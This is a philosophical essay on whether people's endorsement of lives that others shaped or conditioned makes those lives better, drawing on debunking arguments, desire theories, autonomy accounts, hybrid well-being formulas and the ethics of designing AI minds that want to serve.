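Schechter thinks that even loving the work for itself can be debunked. An attitude is debunked, in Schechter's sense, when learning something about its origin makes it less rational for the person to have. On this definition, many attitudes besides beliefs seem open to debunking. A person might learn that a clever marketing campaign caused their preference for a brand of soap, or that researchers caused their fear of lizards by implanting a false memory. A headache can't be debunked, because headaches are neither rational nor irrational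 to begin with.

Schechter's explanation uses fittingness, which is roughly the correctness of an attitude. A belief is fitting if it is true, and a fear is fitting only if there is real danger. Learning the origin of an attitude debunks it by giving the person reason to think that there is no satisfying explanation of how they could have come to have a fitting attitude. If researchers implanted the fear of lizards without caring whether lizards are dangerous, the fear would be fitting only by luck.

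On this account, a wish is debunked by information about its origin, even if that information is misleading. A person who has good but misleading evidence of having been hypnotised has as much reason to distrust the resulting wish as a person who really was hypnotised. But the endorsement of labourers who have never heard of the planners has not yet been debunked.

It is harder to say when a desire is fitting. Wanting something as a means to an end is fitting only if it is a good means. But people also have ultimate desires, which are for things they want for their own sake. Schechter imagines someone who wants to dance like a chicken, for no further reason, and then learns that an entertainer at a party produced this desire by hypnosis. Philosophers who follow David Hume tend to say that ultimate desires cannot be rational or irrational. If so, either no fittingness condition applies to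 the desire or it meets the condition trivially, and learning about the hypnosis cannot debunk it. Schechter allows that Humeans could be right, but finds it intuitive that learning this does debunk the desire. Schechter also thinks that some ultimate desires are plainly irrational, such as wanting to devote years to building the fourth largest ball of twine on the East Coast and keeping it in fourth place.

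Schechter tentatively suggests that an ultimate desire is fitting only if it is authentically due to the person or the person ratifies it, and perhaps only if satisfying it would not seriously harm them. The labourers' desire to serve seems not to be authentically due to them, since the planners gave it to them much as the entertainer gave the guest the wish to dance. But the labourers might ratify the desire after thinking about it. And if training made every desire inauthentic, hardly anyone would have an authentic one. Schechter also considers whether the condition might apply to beliefs and emotions, and warns that it would be hard to state it without ruling out everything people acquire through testimony or training.

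Schechter also mentions a simpler proposal, that a desire is fitting if and only if its object is good. For an objectivist, debunking could then cast doubt on whether a desire is fitting, because the planners might have taught people to want things that are not good. But a desire theorist about well-being thinks that serving a lord is good for the labourer because the labourer wants it. If "good" here means good for the person, the desire makes itself fitting, and learning about the planners could not give the labourer reason to doubt that it fits. Kahane's point about objectivism applies here in another form, since debunking needs a standard that the desire could fail to meet.

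Suppose Schechter's authenticity condition is correct and the desire to serve fails it. A labourer's desire then becomes less rational when they learn about the planners. But satisfying an irrational desire can still be good. The guest at the party might hear about the hypnosis halfway through the dance, think the wish ridiculous, and still want to dance and enjoy it. On a simple desire theory, finishing the dance is still good for the guest. If the news makes the wish disappear, finishing is no longer good in that way, but the same would be true if the guest had got bored. To conclude that the dance was never good for the guest, we need the further claim that only fitting desires contribute to well-being, which Schechter's account of rationality doesn't include.

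Learning about the planners might even make a labourer's life worse. Schechter notes that people who can't get rid of a desire may distance themselves from it, by not acting on it or by leaving it out when they decide what to do. A labourer who did this might feel frustrated after leaving the lord's service or ashamed after staying. On most theories of well-being, this labourer would be worse off than a neighbour who has never heard of the planners.

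### Whom a value serves

The history of a value can also give people reason to abandon it without making any belief less justified. Queloz (2023), in *Debunking Concepts*, distinguishes three ways in which the history of a concept can discredit it:

- Epistemological debunking shows that claims people make with the concept are probably false or unjustified.
- Metaphysical debunking shows that the concept matches the structure of the world badly. Children who had picked up some of their concepts in virtual reality might find them unsuited to physical things.
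- Ethical debunking shows that the concept does not help people to live, perhaps because it serves purposes that they reject.

In Queloz's main example of ethical debunking, a young woman stops believing that the concept of chastity comes from divine commands. She begins to suspect that it mainly serves men who want to restrain women's sexual behaviour. She can still tell who is chaste and who isn't, and her judgements are as true and as well justified as before. But she gradually stops using the concept to decide how to live.

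Queloz writes about concepts rather than endorsements, but people use concepts to endorse their lives, and the planners could have supplied those concepts. Suppose they taught the labourers to admire people who "know their place". A labourer may in fact know her place, and her neighbours may have excellent evidence that she does. Metaphysical debunking would work if the planners had taught that the ranks are natural kinds of people but had drawn the lines for administrative convenience. If they had also selected temperaments to suit each rank, the concept might fit people better with every generation, and this criticism would weaken. The ethical criticism would remain, because the labourer could still learn that her pride in knowing her place saves the upper ranks the effort of making her obey.

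How she takes this news depends on what she cares about. Queloz accepts that the same history can discredit a concept for one person and vindicate it for another. A noble who learns that the concept keeps labourers obedient has a reason to preserve it. If the planners also trained the labourers to want their lords to prosper, the labourers may be delighted to learn that their modesty serves those lords. Thorough shaping can therefore protect a value from ethical criticism by the people who hold it, although an outsider can still object.

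A labourer who does object has a reason to stop valuing her life in these terms. That does not settle whether living by them was good for her. Queloz discusses the hypothesis that the concept of honour arose among people with cattle to protect and no strong state to punish thieves. A man known to avenge even small thefts would have deterred thieves, so the concept was useful. Where the police deter thieves, people need the concept less. But if people benefit from getting what they want, a man in a modern city who longs to be honourable, and is, still benefits, even if he would have been wiser to want something else.

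Perhaps people don't benefit from satisfying a desire that others gave them in order to exploit them. But that is a claim about what makes a life good, and it needs a defence beyond a history of who gained from the desire.

### The belief that endorsement counts

Shapers could also have taught people the theory that endorsement makes lives better. Suppose the planners' schools teach that a life is good for anyone who is content with it. This doctrine suits the planners because they know how to produce contentment, and they would have taught it whether or not it was true. Labourers who discover this are no longer justified in thinking that their contentment makes their lives good, unless they have some other reason to think so.

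Immunity to debunking does not extend to the claim that it is good for people to get what they want. Desire theorists usually mean that this claim is true whether or not anyone wants it to be, so there is an attitude-independent truth that a belief about it can fail to track.

Desire theorists might answer that this general belief is unlikely to have a debunking explanation. Natural selection gave people particular desires, such as the desire to avoid pain, and these already move them to act, so a general belief in the value of satisfying desires would have added little evolutionary advantage. People probably reached that belief by reasoning, after noticing that the things they thought good for them were things they wanted. Kahane is less optimistic, and thinks that among beliefs about well-being, those about pain and pleasure are perhaps the easiest to explain by evolution, with beliefs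 about the value of fulfilling our desires "probably coming a fairly close second". Even if the answer rules out an evolutionary explanation, it does not rule out the planners' influence, because schools can teach people a philosophical theory.

Street might avoid the problem by holding that every truth about value depends on attitudes, including the truth that value depends on attitudes. Berker thinks this is in effect Street's position, but that it leads to a regress, because the dependence must itself depend on attitudes, and so must that further dependence, without end. Theories that avoid the regress by stopping at some level, as Williams's and David Lewis's do, face the same argument Street uses against realists. Berker concludes that Street's own view is no safer than realism. The remaining challenge is the old problem of how to justify trusting our most basic ways of thinking without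 relying on them, and changing one's theory of value doesn't solve it.

Street's view might also let the planners decide whether people's endorsement counts, as well as what they endorse. They might train a population to believe that only obedience matters, and that how people feel about their own lives makes no difference to how good those lives are. If the role of endorsement depends on attitudes too, it seems that endorsement might then add nothing to these people's lives.

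Outside observers' views can be debunked too, since an observer who thinks that endorsement counts may have grown up among people who constantly praised personal choice. Kahane describes followers of a cult who disagree about what makes their leader great, then discover that they believe the leader is great only because someone brainwashed them. They should conclude that they have no reason to think the leader great at all, rather than go back to arguing about why. If the observer's upbringing fully explained every view of well-being that the observer had ever found attractive, the observer would be in much the same position. But this would cast doubt on all those views, including the ones that give endorsement no weight.

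The observer loses a reason to believe in the value. Suppose that a labourer's endorsement adds 10 units of well-being to the labourer's life if endorsement counts in itself, and 0 if it doesn't. An observer who is 80 per cent confident that it counts should expect it to add 8. If the observer discovers that upbringing explains much of this confidence, and lowers it to 50 per cent, the expected addition falls to 5. The labourer's life is no different, because the endorsement still adds whichever amount it added before, 10 or 0.

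### When an origin would cancel the value

If two labourers have the same training, work and desire to serve, but only one has read the planners' records, that labourer may have good reason to endorse this life less. But on a simple desire theory, reading the records makes that labourer's life worse only if it changes what the labourer wants or how things go afterwards. On the same theory, the other labourer's life is no worse for having been planned.

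Many people will think that this cannot be right, and that contentment of this kind was never worth much to either labourer. They may be right, but a debunking argument can't show it, because such an argument is about what people have reason to believe or want once they know where their attitudes came from. To show that an endorsement adds nothing to a life because of its origin, we need a theory of well-being on which endorsement counts only if people came to it, or keep it, in the right way. On such a theory, the planners' influence would matter even if nobody ever found out about it.

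## Which endorsement counts when attitudes can be manufactured

Suppose the planners' successors can afford only one project for the labourers. An irrigation scheme would give them more food. A new school course, at a hundredth of the cost, would make them fonder of the food they already have. If both projects raised the labourers' endorsement of their lives by the same amount, and endorsement is part of what makes a life good, the course would seem to be much better value for money.

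The cheap-value objection is that giving endorsement a constitutive role leads to a conclusion few people find easy to believe. If approving of a life makes it better, and conditioning makes people approve of their lives, then conditioning makes their lives better, often for very little money.

Simple desire theories are the most exposed to the objection. *The Problem of Defective Desires* (Heathwood 2005) defends a version that adds up a person's satisfied desires and subtracts the frustrated ones, weighting each by its intensity. It counts only desires for things people want for their own sake, but those things can be anything. Shapers could therefore train the labourers to want, intensely and all day long, that rivers run downhill. On this theory, the labourers would then have very good lives, and doubling the desire's intensity would double the value it adds.

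Manufactured endorsement is less of a problem for Dworkin's view, which holds that no amount of conditioning can make a worthless life good. But if people despise a life that has independent value, changing their minds about it could still be an easy way to benefit them.

### Accepting the result

Heathwood accepts that people can benefit from desires that others have produced in them. In his example, late-night television advertising makes someone want a Flowbee, a device that cuts hair with a vacuum cleaner. His theory counts a desire as satisfied only if the person still has it when they get the thing. Desires that advertisers create often disappear once the parcel arrives, in which case the purchase does the buyer no good. But Heathwood thinks a buyer who is glad to have the device, and stays glad, is better off. A desire is not defective just because an objectionable process produced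 it.

Heathwood can still say that getting the device was bad overall for a buyer who could not afford it, as the cherry pie was for the allergic person. A desire theorist can criticise the planners in the same way. Satisfying a labourer's wish to serve is good in itself, but the training was bad for the labourer if a different upbringing would have led to more satisfaction overall. This criticism applies to most real oppression, which tends to leave people hungry and tired as well as obedient, but not to planners who train people to want exactly what they will get.

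Bruckner, in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, reaches a similar conclusion about preferences that people form in response to the options open to them. The best-known example is the fox in the fable who cannot reach some grapes and decides he doesn't want them. Bruckner argues that many preferences philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing.

Some cases support this. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch discusses a music lover who wanted above all to be a great composer, found she had more talent for philosophy, and came to prefer philosophy. Enoch thinks her new preference is no less her own, though it may be slightly irrational, since her being unable to compose doesn't make composing less worthwhile. It would be odd to tell her at fifty that a happy career in philosophy had done her no good because at sixteen she would have chosen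 music.

Nobody arranged for the music lover to lack talent so that she would be content, whereas the planners did arrange the labourers' contentment. But it isn't obvious why this should affect how well the labourers' lives go. A person can be wronged without their life going worse, and anger at the planners may lead observers to underrate the labourers' lives. This is a reasonable defence of accepting the result, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because preferring the school course to the irrigation scheme would seem just as odd if a kind government with a small budget were choosing.

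### Creating a want and then satisfying it

The philosopher Christoph Fehige denies that giving people a desire and satisfying it makes them better off. In his example, someone paints the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and gives Kate a pill that makes her want that tree to be red. Kate now has a new, satisfied desire, but she doesn't seem any better off.

Fehige's antifrustrationism holds that frustrated desires are bad and satisfied desires are merely not bad, so someone who satisfies a desire is no better off than if they had never had it. If a desire has an intensity of 10, satisfying it adds 10 to a life on Heathwood's theory and 0 on Fehige's, while frustrating it subtracts 10 on both. On Fehige's view, then, creating a desire can't make a life better, and teaching the labourers to love their food adds nothing to their lives.

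This answer is hard to accept because it implies that a long and happy life containing one unfulfilled wish is worse than no life at all, and that no future could be better than one in which nobody exists. Although antifrustrationism gives no credit for manufactured enthusiasm, it still lets shapers easily raise a population's score by manufacturing resignation. If the labourers want more rest than they get, the planners can train the next generation not to want it. This reduces frustration, and a population with no unmet wants gets the best possible score however little it has.

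A different approach gives priority to the attitudes people already have. Arneson imagined being married to Sam, committed to family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would replace these desires with desires for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television, and would increase his lifetime satisfaction. According to an online essay, *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, Arneson thought that if a friend swallowed the pill by accident, we should be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake. The essay changes the example so that the pill would make Arneson spend his days happily reading about science, and supposes that he would rather keep his current life. It concludes that the pill would then be worse for him, even though he would be more satisfied.

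Suppose Arneson's present attachments will give him 100 units of satisfaction if he keeps them and none if he takes the pill, while the new desires would give him 150. A theory that adds up satisfaction recommends the pill. The essay favours "preference-affecting" views, on which it is good to satisfy preferences but neutral to create satisfied ones. On one such view, a preference counts only if it will exist whatever someone chooses. Arneson already has his attachments when he faces the choice, but he will have the new desires only if he takes the pill, so keeping his attachments is better for him, by 100 to 0. The essay also describes, but does not favour, a compromise that gives new satisfactions some weight, so that a good enough pill could be better for him.

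Preference-affecting views explain what is wrong with drugging rebels until they love the ranks, since the rebels' earlier hopes count against it. But people born into the ranks never had other hopes. If planners are deciding whether to teach newborns to love rank or equality, each love will exist only if the planners choose to teach it, so on the view just described neither counts.

The planners could still compare the two upbringings by how well each society satisfies the wants that children have however they are raised, such as food, sleep and relief from pain. This would favour the irrigation scheme over the school course, which seems right. But it would leave out everything people learn to love, including music and most of their friends. Planners who select temperaments might also be able to change some of the basic wants.

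### Conditions on where an attitude came from

Dworkin gave a more common kind of answer, which is that endorsement must be genuine to count, and not the result of hypnosis, brainwashing or fear. He held that changing people's convictions doesn't improve their lives if the method makes them less able to think about whether the change is a good one. So a grateful adult's endorsement of childhood piano lessons can count, but endorsement produced by Huxley's sleep-teaching doesn't.

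*Liberalism and Paternalism* (1994), a critique of Dworkin in the *Review of Politics*, argues that such limits are arbitrary, given that Dworkin allows later endorsement to count at all. It adds that people often hold convictions without much reflection, and that the law inevitably helps shape those convictions.

The limits have some basis. If living well is a performance, as Dworkin thought, convictions that a hypnotist put in someone's head are hardly part of it. The point about unreflective convictions is harder to answer. If such convictions count when people absorb them from parents and neighbours, Dworkin needs to say why they count for less when people absorb them from a government.

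Many philosophers think that the history of an attitude matters, and an example of Alfred Mele's shows why. In the version given in *Against Willing Servitude* (Bales 2024), Ann is an industrious graduate student, and Beth is less industrious but doing well in her own way. Their dean disapproves of Beth's habits and has her hypnotised into becoming Ann's psychological twin. Both women now have the same values and approve of them equally, but Ann's values seem to be her own and Beth's do not. Nobody could detect this difference from the women's current attitudes alone.

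As Enoch describes it, John Christman's test is whether a person who reflected on what caused a preference would endorse having it. The old Beth would probably have objected to the hypnosis, but the new Beth, who admires hard work, might be grateful for it. Christman's test gives the answer most people expect only if the hypnosis hasn't also changed how Beth reflects.

Enoch thinks that every test that relies only on a person's psychology fails in cases of severe oppression. In a strongly patriarchal society, a woman might go hungry so that her husband can eat more than he needs. She wants to do this, is glad that she wants to, and has no conflicting wish at any level. Enoch argues that her lack of inner conflict may show how deep the oppression goes.

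Enoch proposes that a preference is less autonomous, meaning less fully the person's own, if injustice towards that person shaped it, "even if endorsed". This doesn't depend on what the preference is for. A woman who made a sacrifice out of love might be fully autonomous if nobody in her society expected it of her, while people who were unjustly manipulated into wanting good things would not be fully autonomous.

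The injustice has to affect the preference in the right way. Suppose a kidnapper locks someone in a room for years with little in it except a piano, and the victim comes to love playing. The kidnapping partly caused this love, but Enoch doesn't think that makes the love any less the victim's own. Enoch admits that it is hard to say exactly how this case differs from the hungry woman's.

Autonomy also comes in degrees, on Enoch's account. A preference is less autonomous the worse the injustice was and the more it contributed to the preference. People can later make a preference their own, perhaps by learning how they came to have it and still endorsing it, but Enoch adds that their motives for endorsing it must not have the same defect. A labourer who read the planners' records and still wanted to serve would not meet this condition, because thorough training would have shaped those motives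 too.

*When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* (Pettigrew 2024) offers counterexamples. In one, a gay man in a severely homophobic society likes to solve his problems himself. He can't end the oppression alone, so he reluctantly joins a group of activists, and over the years working with them becomes part of what gives his life meaning. Oppression led him to value collective action, but Pettigrew hesitates to say that he isn't autonomous when he acts on that value. Enoch might treat him like the pianist, although oppression is far more closely connected with the man's activism than the kidnapping is with the piano.

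Pettigrew also worries about societies very like the planners'. Suppose the roles open to women involve caring for others and those open to men reward self-interest. Each sex develops moderate preferences that suit its roles, and the society then satisfies them. Whether the society is oppressive depends partly on whether these preferences are of the bad, nonautonomous kind. But on Enoch's account, whether they are of that kind depends on whether the society is oppressive. Pettigrew worries that there may be no fact of the matter about either question.

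Enoch's account already requires that the injustice be something other than the damage it does to the preference. The planners' society may meet this requirement. If the labourers do most of the work and get the smallest share of the output, the ranks may be unjust whatever the labourers prefer. But then whether their endorsement counts depends on a theory of justice that defenders of the ranks are unlikely to accept.

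Even if the labourers' preferences are not fully autonomous, satisfying them may still do the labourers some good. Pettigrew deliberately takes no position on whether it does, and Schechter's authenticity condition leaves the same question open.

### When power produces its own acceptance

Bernard Williams thought manufactured consent was a problem for the legitimacy of governments. Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, explains that for Williams, a state must offer each person an acceptable justification of its power in order to govern people rather than merely dominate them. Under Williams's "critical theory principle", people's acceptance of this justification doesn't count if it results from the coercive power that the justification is supposed to support.

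Williams imagined disadvantaged people starting to ask why they accept their place. They believe the system is a just one because their instructors told them so, and they trust their instructors because the system gives those instructors authority. They look for an independent way to assess the instructors and find none. Williams thought that if people discover they accept a moral claim only because of someone's power, they have no reason to go on accepting it.

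This principle has an advantage over the tests that Dworkin, Christman and Enoch proposed, because it applies to labourers who never had other values without requiring a theory of justice. It also needn't condemn all public education. Democratic governments teach children to respect democracy, but many later find other reasons to respect it, for instance by reading about dictatorships or seeing a bad government lose an election.

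Aytac argues that the principle is really about knowledge. It rules out the circular practice of relying on the powerful to tell us that the powerful are reliable. Williams hoped that it would also identify subtle forms of coercion, but Aytac thinks it can exclude a person's acceptance even when that person is not being coerced. Some people accept a state's authority because the power it exercises over others supports their own social identity. In the planners' society, a clerk who is proud of not being a labourer might approve of the rulers because they keep the labourers down. The principle excludes this approval because the rulers' coercive power produces it, even though they are not exercising that power over the clerk. Aytac would revise the principle to exclude only acceptance that results from domination.

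If Aytac's reading is right, Williams's principle works much like a debunking argument. It shows that the labourers lack good reasons to believe their rulers have a right to rule, and that the rulers can't cite the labourers' approval in their own defence. This is important for legitimacy, but it gives no reason to think that a labourer who loves working with horses benefits less from the work.

### Shaping from birth

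Beth had her own values before the dean interfered, but the labourers in the planners' society had none before their training, so the planners never had to overrule anyone. The planners could add that all children get their first values from someone else. They might also have taught the labourers to be grateful for their training, so that those who learn about it approve of it too.

Philosophers have discussed a purer version of this case because people may one day design artificial minds that want to serve them. Bales assumes that some future AI systems will matter morally for their own sake and considers ones about as intelligent as humans. These systems enjoy serving, never have to do anything immoral, and could leave whenever they liked. They have wanted to serve from their first moment and have no desires unrelated to service. Bales compares them with Huxley's Deltas, whom the World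 State conditions with electric shocks to hate flowers because people who love nature are of no use to factories.

Steve Petersen has defended creating servants like these. His view, as reported in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (Schwitzgebel and Garza 2020), is that there is nothing wrong with it if the servants take joy in their work and their desires are coherent enough to survive good reasoning. On this view, they are much like a person who really enjoys washing dishes for a living.

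Schwitzgebel and Garza disagree, partly because of cases like a talking cow that introduces itself to diners as the dish of the day and looks forward to becoming their steaks. The cow is as intelligent as the diners and deserves as much moral consideration, but it thinks its life matters less than their dinner. Schwitzgebel and Garza say it lacks self-respect and blame its creators. They also describe Robo-Jeeves, a robot butler who adopts all his owner's preferences. If the owner irrationally prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, Robo-Jeeves must too.

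Bales also objects that the servants' desires depend entirely on other people's. A servant who wants to vacuum only because a human wants a clean room is hardly self-governing. Bales compares such servants to Thomas Hill's example of a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see, though she probably has some wishes of her own, unlike the servants.

These criticisms are about what the servants want, so planners could partly avoid them by giving people different desires. Labourers who want only to please their lord resemble Robo-Jeeves, while those who love horses are more like labradors, which people bred to enjoy retrieving. Bales points out that labradors often want to fetch when no human wants them to, and that they want many other things too.

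Bales therefore also considers when the origin of a desire makes it less a person's own. On Bales's reading of Mele, creators compel their creations to have a desire if the creations can't in practice shed it. The servants can't shed the desire to serve, because they have no other desires that could lead them to resist it. People can't shed the desire for food either, but they can revise many other desires, so an ordinary upbringing leaves them largely autonomous.

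Bales prefers a test on which shaping a being's desires is illegitimate if it fails to respect that being's agency. It is disrespectful to make someone into a tool for satisfying one's own wishes, but not necessarily to choose goals for the sake of a being's flourishing and leave it free to decide how to pursue them. The planners may sincerely have believed that the ranks were good for the labourers, but they left the labourers little freedom to decide anything. Most parents leave their children more freedom than that, but parents who are determined that their children will never question the family religion do not.

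Bales argues that an act can be wrong even if it leaves nobody worse off. For example, a husband who thinks his wife should eat more healthily may wrong her by changing her order while she is away from the restaurant table, even if she ends up no worse off overall. Bales uses this point to answer the objection that the servants have nothing to complain about because they would not otherwise have existed. The planners could raise the same objection about labourers whose temperaments they selected.

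That seems right, but it is a limited reply to the cheap-value objection. The wife may enjoy the meal as much as she would have enjoyed the one she ordered. Similarly, the planners may have wronged the labourers by making them content, but that contentment may still have value. Bales thinks autonomy is a central good in a life. If so, the school course might add 3 units of endorsement to each labourer's life and take away 5 units of autonomy, leaving the labourers worse off even though their contentment still counts. But on this view a life's value no longer depends only on endorsement.

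### Tests that need no earlier self

Schwitzgebel and Garza find another of their cases harder to judge. Sun Probe is a conscious spacecraft built to plunge into the Sun and send back scientific data. It sets off on this mission with its first thought, knows that its designers gave it the desire to do so, and joyfully approves. Second Probe grows up slowly with robot parents, attends a robot school, decides to become a solar scientist, and eventually makes the same fatal plunge for the same reasons. By then, the two probes might be identical except for their memories.

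Schwitzgebel and Garza think that Second Probe's choice is more fully its own, because it has had time to explore other values and ways of life. If an artificial mind can reflect on its values as humans do, they recommend giving it an extended opportunity to explore those values and possibly change them. But they also see something beautiful in Sun Probe, and allow that its existence may be worth celebrating.

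Second Probe's designers had to give it experience and room to change its mind, but they didn't have to consult an earlier self with different values. The planners' successors could try something similar by opening the archives, sending every eighteen-year-old abroad for a year, and allowing anyone to protest or leave. The table applies four tests of this kind to the artificial minds.

| Test | Sun Probe | Second Probe | Bales's willing servants |
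|---|---|---|---|
| Does it still approve once it knows how it came to have its values? | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Has it explored other ways of living? | No | Yes | No |
| Could it refuse or leave? | Unclear | Yes | Yes, but it never will |
| Would it change its mind if it had good reason to? | Probably not | Probably | Probably not |

Opening the archives would expose approval that rests on lies, such as an invented famine. But disclosure does little where the planners have taught people to be proud of their training. Sun Probe, for example, knows exactly why it wants to dive into the Sun and still wants to do it.

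A year abroad would give the labourers something to compare their lives with, which Mill thought a competent judge needed. But they would take their old standards with them, and one who has learned to find equality vulgar may come home more convinced that it is. A much longer stay might replace those standards, but then the labourer's verdict would be no more neutral than that of Paul's vampires. It would probably be most useful to expose the labourers to several societies that want different things from their visitors. If a labourer's approval lasts through all of these influences, it is less likely to depend only on the original training.

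Freedom to leave means little to people who have no wish to go. Bales stipulates that the willing servants could leave at any time and never will. Freedom to leave and to protest is more useful when training is imperfect, as it would be in any real society. It protects people on whom the training failed, and their complaints may prompt their neighbours to think differently. People must also be able to leave without losing too much. A labourer who would lose family, friends and language by going may stay without endorsing the society.

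None of these tests is reliable alone, and requiring people to pass them all would disqualify most people's endorsement. Most people in history have neither seriously explored another way of life nor been free to leave their own. If that meant their endorsement of their lives didn't count, and nothing benefits people without endorsement that counts, then their friendships and achievements did them no good. It is more plausible to treat genuineness as a matter of degree, as Enoch does with autonomy, and to give endorsement less weight the worse it does on the tests.

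Responsiveness to reasons is the hardest of the four for shapers to fake. Suppose the rulers cut the labourers' food by half. If 97 per cent still approve of their lives, the food was making almost no difference to their approval. If approval falls to 40 per cent and rises again when the food comes back, the rulers can keep people's approval only by keeping them fed. This tests what sustains approval now, so it doesn't matter that the labourers never had other values. Ordinary upbringings often pass the test too, since people who grow up loving their town still complain when the water makes them ill.

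If only responsive endorsement counts, or if it counts for much more than unresponsive endorsement, the school course loses most of its advantage over the irrigation scheme. A course that made labourers approve of their lives whatever they had to eat would produce endorsement of very little value, but one that taught them to cook well might produce valuable endorsement, because their approval would depend on the meals being good.

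Shapers can still interfere with what people treat as a reason. The planners might teach that hunger is no grounds for complaint if the lord needs the grain. When food runs short, the labourers become unhappy, ask whether the lord needs the grain, and approve of their lives again when they hear that he does. They have responded to a reason, but it doesn't seem good enough. An observer could avoid judging the labourers' reasons by relying only on those they already accept, but the planners chose those. To say that hunger should have bothered the labourers more than it did, the observer needs a view of what is good for them that doesn't come from their approval.

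## How hybrid views combine endorsement with independent value

Hybrid views of well-being hold that the value of a life or a future depends both on whether the people living it endorse it and on how good it is independently of their endorsement. An observer can therefore judge a society by more than its members' approval while still counting that approval. Hybrid views disagree about how endorsement and independent value combine, and so about how good a contented but badly run society is.

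### Four formulas

Let O be a future's independent value and E the share of its people who endorse it, from 0 to 1. Let w be the weight of endorsement, meaning the value it adds when everyone endorses their world. A hybrid view could take at least four forms:

- Additive: O + wE. Endorsement adds to whatever independent value there is.
- Multiplicative: O × E. Independent value counts only in proportion to how many people endorse their world.
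- Conditional: O if E reaches some threshold, and otherwise 0.
- Disjunctive: either independent value or endorsement can be enough for some good. One formula that fits is the larger of O and wE.

The table sets w at 4 and the threshold at a half.

| Form | O = 8, everyone endorses | O = 8, a quarter endorse | O = 0, everyone endorses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 12 | 9 | 4 |
| Multiplicative | 8 | 2 | 0 |
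| Conditional | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Disjunctive (larger of O and wE) | 8 | 8 | 4 |

These formulas and all the figures in this section are only illustrations. Most philosophers who defend hybrid views don't write them as equations, and nobody has a scale for measuring O or w.

The forms also overlap. A worthless world that everyone endorses scores 4 on the additive formula, so endorsement is enough for some good under that formula too. On Dworkin's additive view, however, endorsement adds only to value that a thing already has. Multiplying O by (1 + 0.5E) would express that better. If everyone endorsed both worlds, one with an O of 8 would still score 12, but a worthless one would score 0.

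Most hybrid theories are about one person's life, and applying them to a population takes some work. Suppose each labourer's life has an independent value of 8, but benefits the labourer only if he or she endorses it. If a quarter of the labourers do, the average benefit is 2, which is what O × E gives. But O × E can be wrong when lives differ in value. If half the lives are worth 10 and half are worth 0, the average O is 5. If only the people whose lives are worth 10 endorse them, the average benefit is 5. If only the people whose lives are worth 0 do, it is 0. O × E gives 2.5 in both cases.

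The conditional form is even further from any theory of individual lives. If 49 per cent of people endorse their world and the threshold is a half, this form assigns no value to those people's lives, even if the lives are good and the people living them endorse them. Defenders of this form need to explain why other people's dissent should matter so much, and the explanation would probably appeal to consent rather than well-being.

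Both the multiplicative and the conditional form give implausible results for bad societies. If a society is so cruel that its O is −10, O × E is −10 when everybody endorses it and 0 when everybody hates it, so hating the cruelty would cancel its negative value. Defenders of these forms therefore need a separate rule for bad things.

### Enjoying what is worth enjoying

*What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit 1984) distinguishes hedonism, on which the best life for a person is the happiest one, from desire theories and from objective list theories, on which certain things are good for people whether or not they want them. Parfit also suggests combining these theories, in a passage quoted in *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good* (Hurka 2019). What is good for someone might be to have knowledge, rational activity, mutual love and an awareness of beauty, "while strongly wanting just these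 things". On this view, either having these things or wanting them would have little or no value without the other.

Parfit was answering an argument for hedonism, which Woodard describes in *Hybrid Theories*. Some hedonists argue that knowledge wouldn't be good if nobody enjoyed it or wanted it, so its value must lie in the enjoyment. Parfit replied that this assumes that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts, which G. E. Moore had denied. Suppose that knowledge alone is worth 0, enjoyment alone is worth 1, and enjoying one's knowledge is worth 10. Taking away the enjoyment would remove all the value, but taking away the knowledge would remove 9 of the 10, so the hedonists' argument doesn't show that the value lies in the enjoyment alone.

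Multiplying objective value by endorsement (O × E) is the simplest formula for Parfit's suggestion, but it matches only roughly. The product is zero if either factor is zero, while Parfit's phrase "little or no value" leaves open whether each half might be worth something by itself. Parfit also describes endorsement sometimes as wanting a thing and sometimes as taking pleasure in it.

Shelly Kagan's version fits the formula better. As Woodard reports it, people are well off if and only if their lives contain objective goods and they take pleasure in those goods. But Kagan distinguishes being well off from having a life that goes well. A labourer who has achieved a lot but takes no pleasure in it may have a life that is going fairly well without being well off. So even if O × E measures how well off a population is, a low score wouldn't show that its future is worthless.

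The pleasure also has to be directed at the good thing. Hurka points out that enjoying chocolate while reading poetry isn't the same as enjoying the poetry, even though both combine a pleasure with a worthwhile activity. This is a problem for using a population's overall endorsement as E. Suppose the planners' society is good because of its music and free hospitals, but the labourers endorse it because of its ranks. E is 1, so O × E gives them the full value of the music and hospitals, even if they take no pleasure in either.

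Multiplying can also produce odd results when enjoyment comes in degrees. In an example from Heathwood that Woodard discusses, you want to reward a friend with a concert. The friend would be ecstatic to hear Madonna and would only mildly enjoy Miles Davis. Suppose Madonna's music scores 3 for worthiness and 9 for the friend's enjoyment, while Davis's scores 10 for worthiness and 3 for enjoyment. Multiplying gives Madonna 27 and Davis 30, so Davis would be the better treat, which Heathwood thinks is clearly wrong. Woodard answers that only some hybrid theories have this result, since others give more weight to how much the friend enjoys the concert.

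### Whether both halves are necessary

Critics of the multiplicative form usually describe a life that has only one of the two ingredients and question whether that ingredient really adds nothing. Hooker, in *The Elements of Well-Being*, argues that the elements of well-being are separable, so people can benefit from one without the others. In a passage that Woodard quotes, Hooker imagines giving a man called Ajay a drink to savour each night before bed. The drink has nothing to do with any worthwhile goal, but Ajay seems slightly better off for it. Conversely, Sarch (2009), in *On the Objectivity of Welfare*, argues that a life without pleasure or pain could still be worth something to the person living it if it were successful enough.

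Kagan's reply to cases like Hooker's is that sensory pleasure may always be a way of enjoying the goodness of one's own body, in which case Ajay is enjoying something good. This might work for the drink, but it doesn't cover the pleasure someone might take in counting grains of sand. It also makes the requirement that pleasures have good objects very easy to meet.

Woodard suggests that hybrid theorists don't need to make either ingredient necessary. He thinks their theories are distinctive because one ingredient's contribution depends on how much there is of the other. The formula O + wE + kOE, where O is independent value and E is endorsement, has this feature. If w is 4 and k is 0.5, a future with an O of 8 scores 8 if nobody endorses it, and a future with an O of 0 scores 4 if everybody does. A future with an O of 8 that everybody endorses scores 16, of which 4 comes from the kOE term.

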